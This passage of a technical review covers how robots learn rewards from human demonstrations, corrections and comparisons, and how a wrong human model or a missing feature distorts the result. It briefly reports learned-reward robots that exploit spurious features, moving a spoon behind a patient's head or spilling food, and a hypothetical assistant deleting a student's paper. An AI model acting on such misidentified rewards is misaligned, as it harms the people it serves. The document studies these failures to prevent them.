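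The fourth scenario produced the opposite error. The learner had the right feature, but a single demonstration left it unsure which candidate was correct. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path drops the cup to the table at once and then slides it along just above the surface. People lowered the cup gradually instead. If the cup starts 50 cm up and the path has 11 evenly spaced points, a steady descent adds up to 275 cm, compared with 50 cm for an immediate drop. The gradual descent therefore scores poorly on the learner's measure, as a demonstration also would if the learner were missing a feature.

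With all 12 demonstrations, the learner settled on the table weights. Bobu and colleagues attribute its initial uncertainty to noise that averages out with more data. Noise may be only part of the explanation, because most people departed from the optimum in the same way. They seem to have understood "close to the table" differently from the designer, or to have also wanted a smooth movement. So a low β after a few demonstrations could mean that a feature is missing, that it is defined in a way people don't share, or that the task is hard to perform. Before concluding that a feature is missing, the learner can ask for more demonstrations and check whether β recovers for any one candidate, which never happened in the second scenario.

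### Corrections with and without the missing feature

For corrections, Bobu and colleagues first ran a case study with 12 new people. They asked each person to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its tilt. The robot recorded the pushes but did not learn from them. The researchers then recalculated β̂ for the same pushes while varying which features the robot's model included, so a push could be well explained with one set of features and poorly explained with another.

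When the robot knew the relevant feature, β̂ was significantly higher (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for poorly explained pushes but varied widely for well explained ones, because some people were much better than others at pushing in the right direction. A low β̂ for one push is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. The poorly explained pushes still changed features the robot did know, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned from those accidental changes.

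The user study tested how much this matters in practice. Another 12 people, most with a technical background, corrected a robot that either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. One version of the robot estimated β, and the other used a fixed β and trusted all corrections. Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and then the path they were supposed to teach, so everyone had the same goal.

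Regret in this study was the difference in feature values between the desired path and the one the robot took. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β lowered regret significantly (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ between the two versions (p = 0.9991). Estimating β also made the weights change less during corrections that the robot's features explained poorly (p = 0.0025), and participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That fits the design, because a robot without a feature for tilt cannot learn to hold the cup upright. Estimating β can only keep it from changing its weight on the table feature when somebody straightens the cup.

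The 521 in the first test is the number of calculations, not people, and the user study also took many measurements from each of its 12 participants. The direction of the effects is believable, but the p-values may overstate their certainty. The robot also had labelled pushes, which a robot in somebody's home would not have.

### What a conflict adds

Bobu and colleagues tested demonstrations and corrections in separate experiments with different people, and did not collect comparisons. When demonstrations and comparisons point to different rewards, each may look well explained if the learner is fitted to it alone.

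Suppose the person from the earlier example, who stands beside route L while she demonstrates but compares recordings of an empty room, takes S in all ten demonstrations and prefers L in all ten comparisons. A learner without a body feature infers from the demonstrations alone that she dislikes length, and from the comparisons alone that she wants to protect the laptop. It estimates β at the top of its range in both cases, and neither result is flagged as a problem. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the conflict, because it would have produced a low β in at least one case.

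Fitting one reward to all 20 choices exposes the problem, but not always through a low β. Suppose the person could also have demonstrated six other routes, each three units longer than S and with a laptop penalty of four. Weights of 0.89 on length and 0.45 on the laptop penalty make S and L equally good and the other six much worse. With these weights and a high β, the model predicts that she will always take S or L, each with equal probability. This gives a log-likelihood of −13.9, the highest any single reward can achieve, compared with −18.2 for weights on length alone. The learner therefore becomes confident that she is indifferent between S and L, which is false on any reading of her choices, and β stays too high to signal the problem.

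However, a shared reward fits much worse than two separate rewards, which explain the same 20 choices almost perfectly, with a log-likelihood close to zero. If her choices had nothing to do with the type of feedback, a split this complete would have a probability of about 1 in 90,000 under Fisher's exact test. A learner with both kinds of feedback should therefore check β for each kind alone, then measure how much the likelihood falls when both kinds must share a reward.

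| β from demonstrations alone | β from comparisons alone | Shared reward | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Fits much worse than separate rewards | A missing feature or a systematic bias |
| Low | High | Fits about as well | Noisy or difficult demonstrations, or a missing feature that matters mainly while demonstrating |
| Low | Low | Fits poorly, but so do separate rewards | A missing feature that varies within both kinds of feedback, or a person with no strong preference |
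| High | High | Fits about as well | The features are adequate so far, or a known feature is standing in for a missing one |

The first row doesn't establish which of its two readings is right, because a person who wants L but demonstrates S out of habit makes exactly the same choices. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell an inadequate hypothesis space from a wrong Boltzmann model. A second kind of feedback doesn't remove that limit, but it does narrow the search for a missing feature, because such a feature, like a bias, causes a conflict only if it affects the two kinds of feedback differently. In the example, a designer who lists what was present during the demonstrations and absent from the recordings will soon list the person herself.

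Researchers who combine demonstrations and comparisons have mostly not looked for such conflicts. Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is the most efficient order, but they assume a single reward in both the proof and their learner. A learner that follows this approach will treat contradictory comparisons as ordinary refinements of that reward.

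Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, begin with a conflict in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One algorithm infers her reward from her words and another from her choices, both with high confidence. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as a joint learner does, gives every reward a low probability, because each reward makes one of the two sources very unlikely. Rescaling these tiny numbers then produces a belief that probably means nothing. They instead propose retreating to a broader belief that covers rewards taking some weights from one source and some from the other, as well as compromises between the two. If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, the assistant should keep flights between those extremes as options and ask her before booking.

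This is a sensible way to act while the cause is unknown, but it will not find a missing feature. In the cup task, the demonstrations suggest a reward that penalizes only length, and the comparisons suggest one that penalizes only closeness to the laptop. Every mixture of the two ignores the person's body. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that at least one source must be confidently wrong, and when a feature is missing, both are.

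### Comparisons can teach the wrong feature

A reward can also predict comparisons very well for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural network rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons in three robot tasks. They then trained robots to maximize the learned rewards and compared them with robots trained on the true rewards.

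| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the comparisons about as well as the true distance did. The robot that maximized the learned reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, where the signed distance is smaller still. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because fast-moving joints happened to be slightly more common in good recordings. Removing features unrelated to the true reward improved the reaching robot's performance considerably, and it did better the more of them were removed.

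Noise in the simulated answers made the resulting behaviour worse without lowering accuracy. Some rewards that correctly predicted 99.5% of held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5%. A learner therefore can't rule out a wrong or missing feature by checking its predictions on more comparisons of the same kind.

Tien and colleagues also removed an important feature from the reward network's input, information about the food on the spoon. With this feature, the robot fed the patient successfully 97.3% of the time. Without it, success fell to 4.0%. The network put too much weight on the remaining features, including the distance between spoon and mouth, and learned to use irrelevant ones such as a joint angle. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward without information about the food still succeeded 99.0%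 of the time, so the failures came from learning the reward without that feature rather than from acting without it.

In the itch task, the network failed even though it had all the raw information it needed, and neither more comparisons nor a larger network fixed this. Performance improved greatly when the researchers supplied a feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch. So a feature can be missing in practice even when the network could in principle compute it.

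Demonstrations provide a check that more comparisons do not. In the feeding task, the robot that maximized the learned reward scored 277 under it, while the robot trained on the true reward scored only 124. Competent demonstrations would look far from optimal under such a reward, and β for them would be low. But the two kinds of feedback would not truly conflict if the true distance to the mouth were available as an input, since a reward based on that distance fits both, and a joint fit could find it. If the reward lacks any measure of the food, the joint fit cannot find a reward that fits both, and the poor fit remains. A learner that compares only its two separate rewards could therefore mistake a spurious feature for a missing one.

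### Finding and learning the missing feature

Once a missing feature has been flagged, the simplest remedy is to let a neural network learn a reward from the raw state (the positions of the arm and the objects) without named features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) takes this approach with three types of feedback. It reports better results than two feature-based methods whenever one or more features were missing, even though one of those methods received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. However, an expressive reward makes later gaps harder to detect, which Bobu and colleagues regard as the most serious limit on situational confidence. In a rich enough hypothesis space, some reward will explain almost any single piece of feedback, so only a large and varied collection can show that no one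 reward explains it all.

The alternative is to ask the person to teach the robot the feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced a type of input in which the person guides the robot from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop to well away from it. She doesn't have to perform the task or balance one goal against another. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls these movements feature traces.

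A neural network then learns the new feature's value at each state. Training treats the states along a trace as a series of Bradley-Terry comparisons, in which an earlier state should have a higher value than a later one. It also pushes the starting points of different traces towards the same value, and does the same for their end points. The learner then adds the feature to its list and works out a weight for it in the usual way. In experiments with a seven-joint arm and a simulated user study, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found that this method needed less data than learning from the raw state and gave a reward that generalized better.

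The full procedure, from detecting the gap to asking for traces and updating the reward, applies to corrections. With demonstrations, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* has the person teach every feature before the combined reward, so nothing in the demonstrations triggers a request for traces. A conflict with comparisons could trigger one, but it would not show which feature the person needs to teach. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends traces to movements of objects in the environment, so a person could teach closeness to the laptop by moving the laptop instead of the arm.

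Two methods from 2026 do identify a feature, but only from a list of candidates that the designer supplies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses the fact that people keep a feature steady across demonstrations when they attend to it and let it vary when they don't. The learner measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. What counts as a large variance differs between features, so the learner compares each measurement with simulated paths, some planned to optimize the feature and others to ignore it. A language model first removes features that look irrelevant to the task. The learner then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

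In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature raised the learner's recovered reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale. New demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how often the diagnosis is correct.

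*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they showed about the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights on irrelevant features are near zero. In simulation, this beat ordinary active learning by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the adjusted starting belief and a sentence telling participants which feature to look at led to better rewards (p < 0.001 for each), although the researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis.

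This is one of the few methods in which demonstrations and comparisons play different parts, and it could hide a conflict. If the learner classes the laptop weight as neglected, it discards the demonstrations' evidence about the laptop before asking for any comparisons, so the comparisons have nothing to contradict. Telling people to consider one feature can also hurt performance. In simulations with only one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few comparisons and then fell, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. To test for a conflict, the learner should use the original demonstrations and comparisons that people answered freely, and adjust its belief only afterwards.

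Neither method can identify a feature that is not on the list. The variance test might help with this too, if the learner applied it to quantities that it can measure but that are missing from its reward. In the second scenario of Bobu and colleagues, the distance between cup and body probably varied much less than it would have over paths planned without regard to the body. That would be a reason to try the distance as a feature. Neither paper tests this use, and with enough measurements, some will vary little by chance.

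### Checking that the new feature explains the conflict

After adding a feature, the learner should refit the shared reward and check whether β rises and the loss of likelihood disappears. In the original cup data, the person chose L in 6 of 20 demonstrations and 16 of 20 comparisons, and the best shared β for weights of 0.6 and 0.8 was only 0.20. Suppose that L passes close to her body in the demonstrations but not in the recordings, and that this adds a penalty of one unit before weighting. Weights of 0.32 on length, 0.42 on the laptop penalty and 0.85 on closeness to her body then reproduce both shares exactly, with β at 2.6.

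This result is weak evidence for the new feature, which could hardly have failed with these data. Her body was next to L in every demonstration and in none of the recordings, so the feature works as a label for the type of feedback. It would account for any disagreement in this direction, including one that came from habit. A feature that the learner trains on the conflicting data has the same weakness. Feature traces have an advantage here because they come from outside that data. Testing the body feature requires data in which her position doesn't match the type of feedback, such as demonstrations she gives while standing away from L.

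## Collecting data that tells the explanations apart

Data can separate two explanations only where their predictions differ. For example, demonstrations from a different position can help distinguish a missing body feature from a habit, because the two would lead to different choices there. Some explanations predict the same choices everywhere, so the learner can choose between them only by assumption.

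### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes, so it works like a human model that rules nothing out in advance. Her policy π is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with π if p(R) = π.

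For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof picks the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The result assumes that the learner already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. Potential shaping also makes the reward ambiguous, but it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity is worse because the rival rewards can be anything, including the exact opposite of the true one.

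A robot also cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which shows that whatever the robot does, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. In the cup task, a robot that flips a coin between S and L has exactly half the worst possible regret, because it takes the worse route half the time.

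Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out contrived ones, such as a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also turn the policy into several absurd pairs, which are therefore almost as simple as possible. In one, the person who demonstrates S and prefers L in comparisons wants nothing and just does what she does. In another, her reward is 1 for each thing she does and 0 for anything else. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't get rid of these pairs.

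This argument has a gap, because a program can be close to the minimum length without being the shortest. If a sensible account of the person were the shortest program for her behaviour, a preference for simplicity would still select it. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but they offer that only as a conjecture. Their reasons are that a sensible account has to include a lot of detail about her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A critic could add that the same argument would apply to physics, where a "law" could just list every event, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

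Reversed rewards are harder to rule out. If we reverse the sign of a sensible reward and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, we get the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length. If the sensible version is three bits shorter, a simplicity prior favours it by 8 to 1, and observing more behaviour can't raise those odds. Either version works for predicting the person, but a robot that acts on the reward needs the right one.

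Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions (about what people want or what counts as reasonable planning) that observation cannot supply. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet while her opponent Bob plays very confidently. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his is better, so the same call fits opposite rewards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help, but interpreting that play already requires assumptions about how people plan.

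### Whether a second kind of feedback helps

Having both demonstrations and comparisons doesn't remove this limit if each has its own unrestricted planner. For any reward, one planner can produce her demonstrations and another her comparisons, both without using the reward. Every reward then fits both kinds of feedback, and the two no longer conflict, because feedback can conflict only under a human model that rules something out.

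Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a robot that learns each state's reward from several sources, some of which may be corrupt. Without a limit on corruption, the robot cannot distinguish a world where every source is right from one where they are all wrong in a consistent way. If at most q sources are corrupt, it can learn the true reward from one source that it knows to be safe, or from a majority vote among more than 2q sources. If we treat each type of feedback as a source and assume that at most one is corrupt, the vote needs at least three types. When demonstrations and comparisons disagree, the robot cannot tell from those two alone which is right, but adding corrections could give it a majority.

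A majority vote among types of feedback is risky when the feedback comes from humans, though. Everitt and colleagues address faulty sensors and say an irrational human probably calls for different assumptions. The same bias can also affect several types of feedback, as false beliefs did in the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, so the majority could be wrong.

A second type of feedback is more useful if the two human models share restrictions. For example, the learner might assume that a feature has the same weight in demonstrations and comparisons, and that a bias in steering is equally strong in every scene. The missing-feature and steering-bias explanations then predict different choices in situations the learner has not yet observed.

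### Learning the bias from data

These restrictions may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a strong preference for immediate rewards could infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the paper so the student could enjoy writing it again.

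Shah and colleagues cite Steinhardt and Evans, who argued in 2017 that a misspecified human model can lead to very bad inferences. Part of their argument is that accurate predictions do little to prevent this. For example, a person might spend 99 days on a boring task to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which she likes boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that has her goal right but gets a few details of her plan wrong may predict fewer days correctly, so choosing the more accurate model would mean choosing the wrong reward.

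One reply is that someone who understands her goal should also predict the details of how she works, which would make up for those mistakes. That helps only if the data include such details. A harder case is a smoker who would keep smoking in every situation anyone could arrange. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted to something he doesn't value. Some people would say he prefers to smoke and merely believes he shouldn't. This disagreement is about what counts as a preference, and no further choice of his would resolve it.

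Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer a person's bias from the data instead of assuming one. Their planner was a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone can't rule out that she is minimizing the opposite reward in every task, so they tried two additional assumptions. One learner was given her reward in some tasks, trained the planner on those, and inferred her rewards in the others. This extends the calibration reward from a single β to the whole planner. The other learner was given no rewards but assumed that she was close to optimal. It first trained the planner to imitate an optimal person, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

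The demonstrations came from 12 simulated people in random gridworlds. One was optimal, five each had a different bias, and the other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. The scores below are the average percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards.

| Learner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
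| Neural planner, assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Neural planner, assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learns the planner and rewards together from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

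Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. The table supports this only for people without noise. For people with noise, the exact planner did far worse, but it assumed almost no noise. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner with a suitable β, which might have done well in both columns.

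The learner with a random start shows what the impossibility result means in practice. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of her actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, more than any other learner, yet acting on its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of her actions and earned 98%. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers the accuracy of any learner, but the contrast still supports Steinhardt and Evans. Testing predictions in new scenes did not reveal that the inferred reward was wrong, because nothing restricted the planner.

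The experiment used 8,000 demonstrated policies per run, far more than any person would provide. Real people may also change how they plan as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well. In one of their models, her choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational person over time. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

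### Varying the scene and the feedback separately

With a restricted human model, the learner can look for situations where the remaining explanations predict different behavior. Suppose a colleague sat near route L during the person's demonstrations, but the comparison videos showed an empty room. As before, the person took L in 6 of 20 demonstrations and preferred it in 16 of 20 comparisons.

She may want to keep the cup away from people, which the reward has no feature for. Or she may wrongly believe that the gripper loosens when someone steers the arm by hand, and that she is therefore more likely to drop the cup on a longer route. This belief doesn't affect her comparisons, because the arm in the videos moves by itself. Each explanation fits the data exactly if it lowers the log-odds of L by 2.23. The 40 choices can't separate them, because the colleague was present in every demonstration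 but none of the videos.

The remedy is to collect both kinds of feedback with the colleague present and with him absent. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. The table gives the predicted share of L in each case. The learner has already observed the combinations in the first and last columns.

| Explanation | Demonstrations, colleague present | Demonstrations, colleague absent | Comparisons, colleague present | Comparisons, colleague absent |
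|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature: distance to people | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| False belief about dropping the cup while steering | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Pure noise in demonstrations | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Missing feature and false belief, half the shift each | 30% | 57% | 57% | 80% |
| Fear of hitting the colleague while steering | 30% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Comparisons with the colleague present are a good place to start. The missing feature predicts L in 30% of them and the false belief in 80%. If the missing feature is the true explanation, each answer raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by an average of

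0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

If the false-belief explanation is true, each comparison shifts the log odds by an average of 0.53 in the other direction. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a shift of ln 20, or about 3.0, so a learner needs about six comparisons on average.

Six comparisons give odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of the true explanation only about 74% of the time if it is the missing feature, and 66% if it is the false belief. With 20 comparisons, both figures are above 95%. The learner can also keep asking for comparisons until the odds for one explanation reach 20 to 1. The wrong explanation has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching those odds, however many comparisons the learner asks for.

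These figures treat 30% and 80% as exact, although each comes from only 20 choices. If the true shares were 40% and 70%, each about one standard error away, the learner would need about 16 comparisons instead of six. It would need even more if she repeated earlier answers without thinking.

Comparisons alone cannot tell all the explanations in the table apart. If she still prefers L in 80% of comparisons with the colleague present, she may have a false belief, noisy demonstrations, or a fear of hitting him with the arm. Demonstrations without the colleague separate these three explanations. She should choose L in 30% of them if she has a false belief, 50% if her demonstrations are noisy, and 80% if she fears hitting him.

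The learner can analyse all four combinations with one formula:

log-odds of L = a + bC + cD + eCD.

C is 1 when the colleague is present and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 for demonstrations and 0 for comparisons. The missing feature makes b negative, and the false belief makes c negative. If both explanations hold, b and c each account for part of the shift. A negative e means the colleague matters more while she is steering, as he would if she feared hitting him. In the original data C and D were always equal, so the learner could estimate only the sum b + c + e.

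Suppose the learner collects 20 choices for each combination. If the missing feature is the true explanation and the learner sets e to zero, the standard error of b is about 0.52, so a shift of 2.23 is about four standard errors from zero. Estimating e is harder because it requires comparing two differences. The standard error of e is about 1.1, so an equally large effect would be only about two standard errors from zero. A learner that finds no significant interaction with this much data should not conclude that there is none.

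The colleague should also come and go in random order. If he always left halfway through, the person's growing familiarity with the arm could look like an effect of his absence. His presence may also matter for reasons other than distance; for example, she might hurry because he is watching. Moving him next to route S would test this, because a wish to keep the cup away from people would then raise the share of L to about 97%, while hurrying would leave it at 30%.

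Even if she avoids the colleague equally in demonstrations and comparisons, the learner can't tell from this alone whether she cares about his safety or overestimates the risk of spilling coffee on him both times. Treating an effect that appears in both kinds of data as part of the reward is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The learner could test this assumption by showing her how rarely the cup spills and checking whether she still avoids him.

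### Separating noise from bias

With or without the colleague, demonstrations separate the false belief from pure noise only slowly, because the predicted share of L is 30% under the false belief and 50% under pure noise. Each demonstration shifts the log odds by 0.08 to 0.09 on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 35 demonstrations. The original 20 give odds of about 5 to 1 for the false belief, which overstates the evidence because the 30% prediction came from those same demonstrations.

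A better scene reduces the number of demonstrations needed. For example, the learner could strap the cup to the gripper so that the person knows it cannot fall. If this changes nothing else, someone with the false belief should now demonstrate L 80% of the time, while someone whose demonstrations are pure noise should still do so 50% of the time. About 15 demonstrations would then give 20-to-1 odds on average.

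Repeating identical queries tests whether the variation in a person's choices is noise. A good fit to the Boltzmann formula doesn't establish that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that econometricians derive the same formula for a person who always makes her best choice, but whose reward includes things the observer cannot see. Variation that the learner treats as error may therefore be a sensible response to something it doesn't measure.

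Suppose each of the 20 demonstrations started from a slightly different position, and the learner has the person demonstrate again from exactly the same positions. If she takes L with a probability of 0.3 each time, her two choices from a position will match 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, of the time. If something about the position determines her choice, they should nearly always match. Assuming a 95% match rate in that case, five to nine repeats are enough on average to favor the correct explanation by 20 to 1, depending on which one it is.

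She may also match her earlier choice because she remembers it. The learner can make this less likely by spacing out the repetitions and, for comparisons, swapping the left and right videos. Even with repetition, a hidden influence that changes from moment to moment will look like noise, and a consistent answer may come from a habit as easily as from a preference.

### Asking directly

The learner can ask whether it matters how close the cup passes to people. The answer is another kind of feedback and needs its own human model. Suppose she would say yes 90% of the time if distance mattered to her and 20% of the time if it didn't. A yes then multiplies the odds for the missing feature by 4.5, about as much as three comparisons with the colleague present. If a leading question raised the 20% to 60%, a yes would multiply the odds by only 1.5, less than one average comparison.

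The answer to an open question such as "Why did you take that route?" is harder to turn into a likelihood, but it can point to a feature nobody had listed. The person may not know her reason, or may make up a plausible one afterwards, so the learner should treat her answer as a hypothesis to test in a new scene.

Questions can also reveal false beliefs. If she says the cup has a one in five chance of falling, but the gripper has never dropped one, her belief is false. She may still have taken S for another reason.

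The learner should ask these questions after collecting the choices, because a question about people near the route may lead her to give distance more weight in those choices.

### Teaching in several environments

Changing the task's layout also helps determine the weights of known features. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out rewards that feedback in a second environment would. This happens when trajectories in the second environment can differ in their features in ways that no pair of trajectories in the first can.

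In the cup task with β = 1, for example, choices between S and L in the original layout show only that 2p − l = 1, where p is the weight against the laptop penalty and l is the weight against length. On a second table, where L is two units longer than S and avoids a penalty of one, her choices show that p − 2l = −0.4. Only l = 0.6 and p = 0.8 satisfy both equations.

Larian and colleagues use this idea in a teaching algorithm called HSCOT (Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching). Each piece of feedback in each environment places constraints on the weights. The algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until the chosen environments cover them all. It then picks feedback within those environments in the same way.

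They tested HSCOT in small gridworlds and in a navigation task with lava, varying the layouts but keeping the true reward the same. They compared it with a teacher that gave the same amount of feedback in randomly chosen environments. In layouts the learner had not seen, rewards learned from HSCOT led to zero regret in the gridworlds and almost zero in the lava task, while random teaching left noticeable regret. HSCOT needed only about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and type of feedback. Random comparisons were particularly uninformative in the lava task because the two trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

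This teacher already knows the true reward, makes no mistakes and uses the learner's own features. A learner trying to explain a conflict has none of these advantages. It can still choose layouts that produce new feature differences, since it can calculate these differences for any two routes without knowing which one the person prefers.

However, more layouts will not necessarily expose a bias. Suppose the person with the false belief about the gripper thinks that the risk of dropping the cup grows in proportion to the length of the route. When she demonstrates, this belief has the same effect as a stronger dislike of long routes. With β = 1.39, a shift of 2.23 for one extra unit of length corresponds to an extra weight of 1.6, so she demonstrates as if her weight against length were 2.2 instead of 0.6. Demonstrations in fifty layouts would all point to 2.2, and the learner would become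 very confident in the wrong number. Comparisons in the same layouts would point to 0.6.

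## How far a wrong human model distorts the inferred reward

A learner that fits one reward to conflicting feedback will not correct itself as more feedback arrives. If its model of the human is misspecified, its estimate settles on the candidate reward that best fits the data, and its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking even if that reward is far from the true one.

Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the person makes choice c with probability P(c) and the model predicts Q(c), the divergence is

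D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln(P(c) / Q(c)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-likelihood per choice that the learner loses by using the model's probabilities instead of the person's real ones. It is zero when the two match exactly. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the beliefs of a Bayesian learner with a wrong model concentrate on the parameters with the smallest divergence. Halbert White published the matching result for maximum-likelihood estimates in 1982.

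In the cup task, the shared probability of L that minimizes the average divergence is the pooled share, 0.55. With 400 choices in the same proportions as the original 40, the estimated log-odds stay at 0.20 but the standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.00 to 0.40. Her actual log-odds are −0.85 in demonstrations and 1.39 in comparisons, both outside that interval. White also derived standard errors that remain valid when the model is wrong, but here they would be about the same size. They measure how much the estimate would vary between samples, which is little even though the estimate is wrong.

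A learner with only a few candidate rewards becomes even more certain. Suppose it considers only d = 1 and d = −1, with β = 1. Each choice of L multiplies the odds in favour of d = 1 by e (about 2.7), and each choice of S divides them by e. The original 22 choices of L and 18 of S give odds of about 55 to 1. Ten times as much data gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

The pooled estimate also depends on how much of each kind of feedback the learner collects, even if nothing about the person changes. If more than 60% of the choices are demonstrations, the pooled share of L falls below one half and the learner concludes that she prefers S. With 300 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the log-odds are −0.30, about three standard errors below zero.

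Theoretical work on how far the best-fitting reward can be from the true one follows two main lines, which reach very different conclusions.

### A tiny model error with a large reward error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies learning from demonstrations. The learner assumes that the person follows a policy π̃, which gives the probability of each action in each state for any reward parameters θ, but she follows a different policy, π\*. The learner picks the parameters θ̃ that make her actions most probable under π̃. The reward error is ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

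Their first result is negative and applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any positive ε, they construct a person whose behaviour diverges from the model by at most ε in every state and under every reward. The learner still infers a reward far from her true one. Every action in the data is her most likely action, so unusual actions do not explain the error.

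1. Fit the assumed model to the demonstrations, which gives θ̃.
2. Choose a true reward θ\* that is far from θ̃.
3. Let the person behave exactly as the model assumes under every reward except θ\*.
4. Under θ\*, raise the probability density in a very narrow interval around each recorded action, so that no other action is more likely.

Because the intervals are narrow, almost no probability moves into them, and the divergence can be as small as we like. A learner with the correct model would infer θ\* from the recorded actions, while the learner with the assumed model infers θ̃.

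Suppose a person guides the cup past the laptop at 31.4 cm, and the learner infers that she wants to protect the laptop. In fact, she happens to like passing things at exactly 31.4 cm and doesn't care about the laptop. At every other distance, she behaves as the human model predicts.

Hong and colleagues put the squared error in this theorem at more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. That is slightly too strong, because if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25. But a squared error of a quarter of the largest squared distance is always possible, so the theorem's main point still holds.

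Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. No distance is more likely than 31.4 cm, but the interval around it is so narrow that she would hardly ever produce these demonstrations. A small divergence also limits how far the probability of any group of actions can differ from the model's prediction. With a divergence of 0.0002, the difference is at most one percentage point.

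### When the reward error stays in proportion

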